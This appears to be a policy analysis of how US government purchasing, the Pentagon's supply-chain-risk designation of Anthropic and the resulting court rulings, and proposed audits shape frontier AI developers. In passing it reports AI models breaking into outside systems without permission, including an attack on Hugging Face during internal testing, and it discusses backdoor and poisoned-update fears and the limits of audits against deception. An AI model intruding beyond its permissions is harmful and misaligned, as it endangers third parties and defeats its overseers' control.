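Government agency contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business ahead of IPO*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, so if the percentage is for that year, agencies paid the company less than $46 million. That total may well exclude federal work that reached Anthropic through contractors and cloud companies.

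Some private customers are much bigger. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

| Group | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency contracts | Under 1% | One year | Mint |
| Each of the two largest customers | 12% | 2025 | ITPro |
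| Five largest customers together | About 25% | January to September 2026 | ITPro |
| Customers later found to have broken its rules or terms | 5% to 7% | January to September 2026 | The Indian Express |

Each of those two customers paid about $550 million in 2025, roughly as much as Anthropic expected to earn from the whole public sector in 2026. By 2026 no single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of revenue, and more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous year. This makes it easier for Anthropic to do without any one buyer, including the government.

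The last row of the table helps show how much purchasing could influence Anthropic's safety decisions. Anthropic keeps earning money from suspected rule-breakers while it investigates them, and warns investors that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue. On the table's figures, blocking all of those customers at once would cost it several times as much revenue as losing every agency contract.

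The Pentagon's contracts are also smaller than their announced values suggest. In the summer of 2025 it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That figure is a ceiling, and the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it announced their agreement. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so even the full amount would have averaged $100 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of the February run rate. Anthropic's executives gave a somewhat higher estimate, valuing existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million a year.

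Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for chatbots under deals that GSA announced in August and September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year of access. Google charged each agency 47 cents for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months of Grok. At an assumed commercial price of $20 per user per month, a year of access for an agency with 50,000 users would cost $12 million. Serving those users costs the developer more than it charges, so M is negative on such a deal.

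GSA got a low price, but losing a $1 contract would cost the supplier almost no revenue. The low prices suggest that developers value something beyond the payment, such as later sales at full price or the reassurance private customers get from seeing the government buy the product. Anthropic's executives projected that public-sector business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. An agency's best threat is therefore to withhold future business, but that threat weakens if the developer's other sales grow just as fast.

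Anthropic may not be typical. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Mint. Federal officials might therefore have more influence over xAI than its chatbot sales suggest, although ordinary procurement rules don't let an agency cancel a rocket launch because it objects to an xAI model.

### A separate version for the government

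A developer can make a government version by changing the model's filters and instructions, which is usually the cheapest form of F, or by training the model further for one customer. Anthropic told the court in its *Complaint* (2026), filed against the government that March, that it had developed Claude models to help the Pentagon protect national security. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic had introduced Claude Gov, a range of models for national security customers, in June 2025, and said that these models refused less often when handling classified material.

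Once a developer has a separate government version, using it to meet another purchasing rule costs less because the developer already has the separate servers, cleared staff and testing procedure. If the first version cost $50 million a year and a new filter adds $1 million, the relevant F for the filter is $1 million.

Some requirements are much harder to limit to the government's version of a model, such as the June draft's ban on adding partisan bias through training data. A developer that had to change that data could hardly pre-train a second frontier model for one customer, so it would have had to change its general model or decline the contract.

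The time a developer has to comply also matters. In June 2026, export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required the company to keep foreign nationals off the models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, which a software executive quoted by ITPro said was the only way to comply in time, and restored them after the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. Sorting customers by nationality would presumably have cost far less than a complete shutdown, but no system for doing so was ready. A developer can't avoid an export control by giving up a contract, as it could with a procurement rule, but the episode suggests that a sudden demand can affect every customer where a slower one would have led to a special version.

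### Do private customers follow?

Even a small group of private customers could be worth more to a developer than the whole public sector. On the same assumptions, private customers who account for 1 per cent of a $65 billion business bring in about $290 million of margin, compared with an estimated $225 million from the public sector. Private customers can also leave quickly. Around 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut their spending without breaking a contract.

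The best quantitative evidence that private buyers follow public ones comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Simcoe and Toffel studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private rating scheme. The rules didn't apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and with similar numbers of Toyota Priuses, a proxy for environmental attitudes, and counted the private buildings registered for LEED between 2001 and 2008.

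The cities with a purchasing rule had 2.1 more private registrations a year, which Simcoe and Toffel describe as a 30 per cent increase. Neighbouring cities without a rule also had an increase of about 12 per cent. Officials there had less reason to give green projects special treatment, so such treatment is a less likely explanation for their increase. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the estimates were still positive for both groups but statistically significant only for the neighbours. This makes the 30 per cent estimate for the adopting cities less certain.

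Simcoe and Toffel think the rules mainly solved a coordination problem. Property developers were waiting for architects and contractors who understood LEED, and those professionals were waiting for enough work to justify learning it. Guaranteed public demand gave both sides a reason to start. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 22 per cent in the adopting cities, though this result only just reached the weakest conventional level of significance. The policy had no greater effect in greener cities, which makes it less likely that the policy worked simply by raising awareness.

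Simcoe and Toffel also warn against applying their findings where the government buys a small share of the market, where adopters gain little directly, or where the standards are already mature. Government accounted for 26 per cent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, but perhaps 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Green buildings rented for 3 to 5 per cent more, whereas a stricter test for biological weapons knowledge gives an ordinary business customer almost no benefit. Only the third warning does not apply to AI, since the standards for testing frontier models are not yet settled. If the construction result carries over anywhere, it is probably to the supply of independent evaluators, who may be waiting for steady demand as the architects were.

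Registration also only meant that the owner intended to certify. Most owners probably did certify, but LEED gives more credit for design features than for measured energy use, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. As with ISO 14001, a purchasing rule can spread a label faster than the results the label is supposed to indicate.

### The government's order for cars with airbags

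In the early 1980s, American carmakers had largely stopped work on airbags. The safety regulator, NHTSA, had withdrawn a rule requiring automatic crash protection, and its head, Raymond Peck, looked for other ways to keep airbag development going. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a Ford engineer suggested reviving a disused pilot plant, and he and Peck planned for GSA to order 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags. Ford delivered them as 1985 Tempos.

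The government paid an estimated $1,050 extra for each car with airbags, or about $5.3 million in all, according to *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO thought the order was too small to prove statistically that airbags saved lives, but expected it to show whether manufacturers could make them and whether drivers would accept them. When the cars arrived, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped that manufacturers would offer airbags to everyone and that private businesses would "follow suit" (Dole 1985, in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

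Private buyers were slow to respond. Ford offered the airbag as an $815 option, and by February 1987 it had sold only 455 Tempos and 294 similar Mercury Topazes with one. It later cut the price temporarily to $295. The government didn't buy consistently either. Although it bought about 50,000 vehicles a year, it bought none with airbags in 1986 because it couldn't agree on a price with Ford, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). UPI's *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* reported that a later order for 1,500 brought the total to 6,500.

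The fleet did produce useful experience. By March 1989 airbags had inflated in 167 crashes involving federal cars and specially fitted police cars, with no severe or critical injuries (Roberts 1989, *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*). But the large increase in airbag production came with regulation. The Supreme Court had ruled against withdrawing the original rule, and a new one applied to all cars from the 1990 model year. Albaum cites an industry survey projecting that production of cars with driver airbags would rise from 480,000 in the 1989 model year to 3.3 million in the next.

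The new rule didn't require airbags, since manufacturers could fit automatic seat belts instead. Albaum attributes the choice of airbags to buyers' belief that they were safer, and he thinks federal contracts had allowed a small airbag industry to survive until then. He was an insurance executive on the board of an institute that campaigned for airbags, and he says he isn't neutral. Even so, he gives the purchase the fairly modest role of preserving and testing the technology before a legal duty created the volume.

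The airbag order differs from federal AI purchases in ways that matter for leverage. The government asked for airbags before Ford built the cars and paid the extra cost, whereas in the 2025 AI deals it bought existing products for about a dollar.

### Cloud companies and defence contractors

These figures may understate the government's leverage, because it can also influence developers through other companies. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025. Both are federal contractors that also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. If the government persuaded them to apply a condition to every sale of Anthropic's models, the condition would affect nearly half of the developer's revenue. Defence contractors would probably respond faster, because many depend on the Pentagon for much of their income. Anthropic's executives told the court that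 exclusion by the Pentagon could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, far more than the Pentagon itself was expected to spend.

Buying through contractors increases the government's leverage only if the contractors extend its terms to their other business. GSA's final clause passes duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a cloud company can comply just in the part of its service reserved for agencies. The contractor then builds the separate version, and the developer may not have to pay for it.

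Cloud companies would also have good reason to resist a broader condition, and to try to get it changed, if accepting it meant losing a large AI customer. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, a total of about $269 billion. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which those three companies share with Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion. The spending commitments and the contract cover different periods, and each company has other federal work.

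The government is most likely to succeed here with a condition that puts little burden on the cloud company and a moderate burden on the developer, such as proof that an outside evaluator has tested the model. Amazon or Google could ask every developer for the same document. They might hesitate, because they would then face the same request about their own models.

### Models the government never buys

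A purchasing officer normally sees a model after the developer has made the most important decisions about it. By then, the developer has chosen the training data, finished the training run, tested the results and often used the model internally for weeks or months. The officer can reject the product or ask for different filters, but it is too late to delay training.

Terms can still influence the next model if the developer expects them to last, but federal AI terms haven't been stable enough for that. A developer working at Anthropic's earlier pace would have released about three models in the time it took the order on "woke AI" to become a final contract clause. A developer planning a training run in the summer of 2025 had little idea what the clause would require.

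Internal deployment is a harder limit on the government's leverage as a buyer. If a developer keeps a model for its own engineers, M for that model is zero because agencies have no orders to cancel.

An agency could in principle refuse to buy a developer's chatbot unless the company also followed certain rules for its internal models. The developer couldn't satisfy that condition with a separate government version, so it would comply only if M + S exceeded C. At the earlier estimates, it would accept a restriction that cost $200 million and refuse one that cost $1 billion. S would have to be large for the threat to work against a company that expected its unreleased model to put it months ahead of its rivals. The agency would also need a way to check compliance inside the company, which an ordinary purchase of chatbot access doesn't provide.

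Anthropic's prospectus describes two changes to training in 2026 and attributes neither to a buyer. According to The Indian Express, the company delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The protection against theft resembles what Congress has told the Pentagon to require of its AI suppliers. A supplier that already has such protection for its own reasons would have to change little to accept that contract term, and the Pentagon could take little credit for the protection.

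## What did the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show?

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its last two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to cut it off from every federal agency and every company that did business with the military. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else. The government threatened far more of Anthropic's business than its own orders, so the case shows how one frontier developer responded to much heavier pressure than a purchasing rule creates.

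### A contract with two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to spread AI tools across the department.

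Anthropic controls the use of its commercial models by training them to behave as intended, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and making customers accept a usage policy. Its controls on military use were looser. The monitoring software on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk but couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two contractual limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

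In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left little room for an exception.

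### What each side argued

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a lawful use could still collect more about Americans than the user intended. He presented Anthropic's limits on these uses as a judgement about how the models fail, not about how the military should run its operations. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

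The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not control military decisions. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people determine what the armed forces do, and that a technology company's terms of service can't override them. Michael said Anthropic told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces real operational uncertainty when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over lawful uses.

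Michael added an argument about trust in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a question one of its executives had reportedly raised about Claude's use in an operation.

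The argument about who decides is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. It may also justify keeping Claude out of weapons that contractors build, because Anthropic's limits could restrict what those weapons do. But it doesn't justify stopping a shipbuilder from using Claude in its civilian business, which is what Hegseth went on to order.

### From an ultimatum to two designations

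Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable.

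Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and allowed six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon and Google, which sold Anthropic's models and owned shares in it, choose between Anthropic and their defence contracts.

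On 3 March Hegseth signed papers formally designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. Such a designation allows an agency to exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

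### The two statutes

Both statutes require the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on attacks through the military's technology suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
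| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |
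| Effect in early December | Permanently blocked | In force for defence contracts |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objects to the Pentagon using a law against sabotage to punish a company for its public statements and negotiating position.

Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial business and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on 8 April. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war. The Pentagon could then keep Anthropic out of defence contracts,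 but the company could work with other agencies.

The Pentagon reaffirmed its section 4713 decision on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), and the appeals court joined it to the first.

### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she found no basis for suspecting that it would sabotage its own product. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. But Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it can't reach a model once the model is running on military systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government then retreated to arguing that Anthropic might supply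 a "poisoned" update. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do that.

In her view, only its public criticism set Anthropic apart, and the government had punished it for protected speech. She also found that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The Pentagon had broken its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial business with Anthropic.

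### Training as "manipulation"

According to the National Law Review's summary, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, within the meaning of section 4713, by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress was concerned only with bad motives. The majority disagreed, reasoning that people can manipulate things without meaning harm and that the section concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive and attributed its different result mainly to the narrower wording of section 3252.

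The two courts also read the same events differently, so the wording doesn't explain everything. Both considered that the Pentagon kept negotiating while the dispute was public. Lin thought that an offer of a contract a day after the designation suggested officials didn't really fear sabotage. The majority thought that the Pentagon's continued interest in a deal after Anthropic had called for AI safety limits showed it wasn't retaliating for the company's views. Either inference is reasonable, but the timing favours Lin's. She noted that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

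The courts also disagreed about whether milder measures would have worked. Lin found that officials had merely asserted that such measures would fail. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every military system that used Claude.

The holding on training is probably the most important part of either ruling for developers, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In the worked example of the model that could attack networks, the developer might have removed the hacking skill during post-training. On the majority's reading, a defence secretary who wanted that skill could treat the training as manipulation, although he would still have to make the other findings. The National Law Review gives a more ordinary example, in which a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might count as a supply-chain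 risk because it could deny the government access.

The holding also fits poorly with the dispute that led to it, because the Pentagon objected to two sentences in a contract, and accepting its wording would not have changed Claude's training. But trained refusals can cause problems for the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

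### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. For example, a rule against "smashing, poisoning or otherwise altering" the plants in a public garden presumably doesn't stop the gardener from pruning them. She likewise read "otherwise manipulate" to cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced, even in good faith, a lawful restriction the government disliked.

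At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are reasonable worries about using AI in war, but they apply to every large language model. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other such models.

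On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Its position is that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

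Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling on the facts may help Anthropic. The full court had not announced a decision by early December.

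### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic's executives expected $150 million or more a year from the Pentagon, but that was only part of the potential loss. They predicted that, if all the measures stood, the company would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 revenue overall. NDTV's *Anthropic Turns To Court After Pentagon's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* quotes the company's lawyers as estimating a loss of at least hundreds of millions. Anthropic had a reason to predict large losses, because it had to show serious harm to get an injunction. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government offered no evidence against the forecast.

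More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion about the designation. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Several law firms suggested that clients reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

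Yet Anthropic's annual run rate reportedly more than quadrupled between February and the end of July, and the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on the political news site Freedom Bunker, reports that the shares sold for $83 in the offering and closed at $97.17 on the first day, and that a CNBC interviewer put the company's value at almost $2 trillion. The next morning, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares traded at about $87 before the market opened, but they were already falling before he spoke, so his remarks can't explain the whole drop.

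The government argued in California that Anthropic's rising valuation undermined its claim of harm, and the D.C. Circuit majority made a similar point, citing a reported valuation of more than $900 billion. The valuation is fair evidence that the section 4713 designation alone hasn't crippled the company. It is weak evidence about the broader ban's effects, because that ban was in force for only 27 days before Lin suspended it. Lin attributed the company's later success to the suspension, and the executives' largest forecast assumed that the ban would continue.

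Growth can also hide a large loss. Between February and the end of July, Anthropic's run rate rose by about $300 million a day. If customers worth $3 billion a year had left because of the designation, the company would have replaced that revenue in ten days, and its sales chart would have looked much the same. The share price can hide a loss too, because it already reflects whatever investors expect the exclusion to cost. A 2 per cent fall in the value of a $2 trillion company would be $40 billion, but it would be hard to notice in a share price that fell by about 10 per cent overnight.

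The publicity may also have attracted customers who admired the refusal. Measuring the net effect would require comparing similar customers with and without defence business, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed.

### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes and ruled out mass domestic surveillance and certain uses in autonomous weapons. The wording it published relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, so it gave the military more room than Anthropic's flat prohibitions would have.

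OpenAI also described technical safeguards that it would control. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his view deserves some caution. In principle, a filter could limit the military more effectively than a contract term that Anthropic could not enforce. But if the filter blocked a lawful task, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would seem to apply to it at least as easily as to Anthropic's training.

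Less is known about the other suppliers, whose full contracts aren't public. Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any developer that has signed a new one since then, including Google or xAI, has presumably accepted "any lawful use" unless officials made an exception. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

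### What the pressure changed

The Pentagon won most of what it wanted before it threatened Anthropic. During the private negotiations, Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions on military use. The public record shows no further concessions after the ultimatum, and no sign that Anthropic retrained Claude to satisfy the Pentagon. In his November interview, Michael complained that Anthropic still prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. Those prohibitions are broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been describing the company's ordinary terms of service.

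Money alone doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal. Claude Gov already existed, so deleting two contract terms for one customer would have cost almost nothing, while keeping them put billions of dollars at risk. Amodei cited the company's founding purpose and concerns about the model's reliability. Large buyers can't count on their spending to overcome such objections, although most suppliers probably have fewer of them.

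The pressure spread to private companies mainly through contracts. Under a standard federal clause, a contractor may not use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, a company-wide accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may therefore remove Claude entirely to be safe.

The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in its operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the government was still defending the designations in court.

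The Pentagon used this pressure to obtain fewer restrictions, as the civilian purchasing agency had briefly tried to do in its first draft clause. Neither Hegseth in his ultimatum nor Michael in his memo asked Anthropic to test for dangerous capabilities, delay a release or change how its staff used unreleased models. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, developers that want defence work will have a reason to train fewer refusals into the models they sell to the military, though most could limit that change to a government version.

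## Could these instruments be made to reach further?

The Pentagon used its contracts to press a developer to loosen its restrictions, but several advocacy groups, researchers and members of Congress want the government to use contracts, standards and testing to tighten such restrictions. How much their proposals could achieve depends largely on whether they cover a developer's whole operation or only the models it sells.

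### Buying only from developers that pass an audit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the president in May to give federal contracts only to developers whose new models had passed a government evaluation before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend accredited private auditors instead, with the strictest requirements for AI that agencies buy for health and defence.

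The group's condition would affect testing and release, but a developer could still use an unapproved model internally. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including internal deployment, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions. A developer couldn't satisfy such an audit by making a separate version of its model for the government.

Suppose the audit costs $20 million a year. On the earlier estimates, government business and the private sales that follow it are worth $325 million a year to Anthropic, and delaying a release for everyone by a month costs $240 million. Anthropic would accept the audit and a one-month delay to fix what the auditors found, but it would give up the government's business if the auditors wanted a two-month delay.

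A passed audit could also mislead buyers. After its models broke into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Outside auditors with less access would probably have missed the problem too, and an agency might have trusted the model more because of their certificate. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Independent experts are also scarce. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that enforcement means little if the only people able to audit these systems work for the companies that make them.

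Agencies might not need a new rule. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains that an agency can first give bidders extra credit for joining a voluntary testing scheme and later make participation a condition. FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, began as OMB guidance and quickly became a practical requirement, and Congress later wrote it into law. Her most encouraging precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate federal line. That incentive may be weaker for AI developers, who can much more easily confine a safety filter to the government's copy.

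A president could use the same methods to weaken safeguards. Jacobin's *Trump’s Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* (2026) objected that GSA's March draft would have let officials force companies to drop safety protocols. According to Tillipman, a June presidential memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that reviewers step aside while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That rule would have kept Pentagon officials from reviewing Anthropic's models, but it wouldn't have stopped the president from ordering every agency to stop using them.

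### Money and a legal mandate for CAISSI

CAISSI, the federal testing centre, has support from both parties and from industry. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That month Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, published his request that the administration let the centre keep working and publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). OpenAI has also called for more funding, the Associated Press reports. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, goes further and proposes mandatory vetting, by the centre or by private verifiers, to catch unsafe models before release.

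More money would pay for better tests, but a developer could still ignore the results. A mandate would have to specify what officials can do about a bad result, and when. The most detailed plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), proposes a permanent team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

| Proposal | What officials could do | Does it cover internal use? |
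|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Test covered models for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and make recommendations that developers generally have to follow | Depends on how the regulations define deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | No; it covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, as well as development |
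| *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* | Examine developers continuously, and halt dangerous work for 72 hours before asking a court for an extension | Yes |

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because the attack began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The broader FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan sponsor, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use as well as sales, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

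The American AI Security Act assigns testing to the NSA rather than CAISSI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could deploy its model if the government missed its own deadline. An understaffed reviewer would therefore approve models by default, so an unfunded mandate could do more harm than good. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

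The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* proposed voluntary testing by the centre instead of a mandate, and found it unclear what existing law would let a president impose one.

A stronger testing centre would also be more useful to a White House that wanted to punish or protect a company. Tillipman would have CAISI publish common standards, let accredited outsiders do some of the testing, and keep only the classified details with the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments, because they don't depend on developers for money. But the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court, would choose these centres and already funds several, so they might not be independent of it.

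### A standard written for frontier models

Illinois will require annual audits, the first in any state according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), but auditors still lack a common standard to apply. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum requirements for every developer's safety framework, including thresholds for hacking, weapons, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research, and conditions for stopping development. Examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was strict enough. In the paper's example, a policy of considering serious cyber risks "case by case" would presumably fail the second check. The regulator would update the requirements regularly but could never accept a lower margin of safety, so a developer couldn't withdraw a promise as Anthropic did in February.

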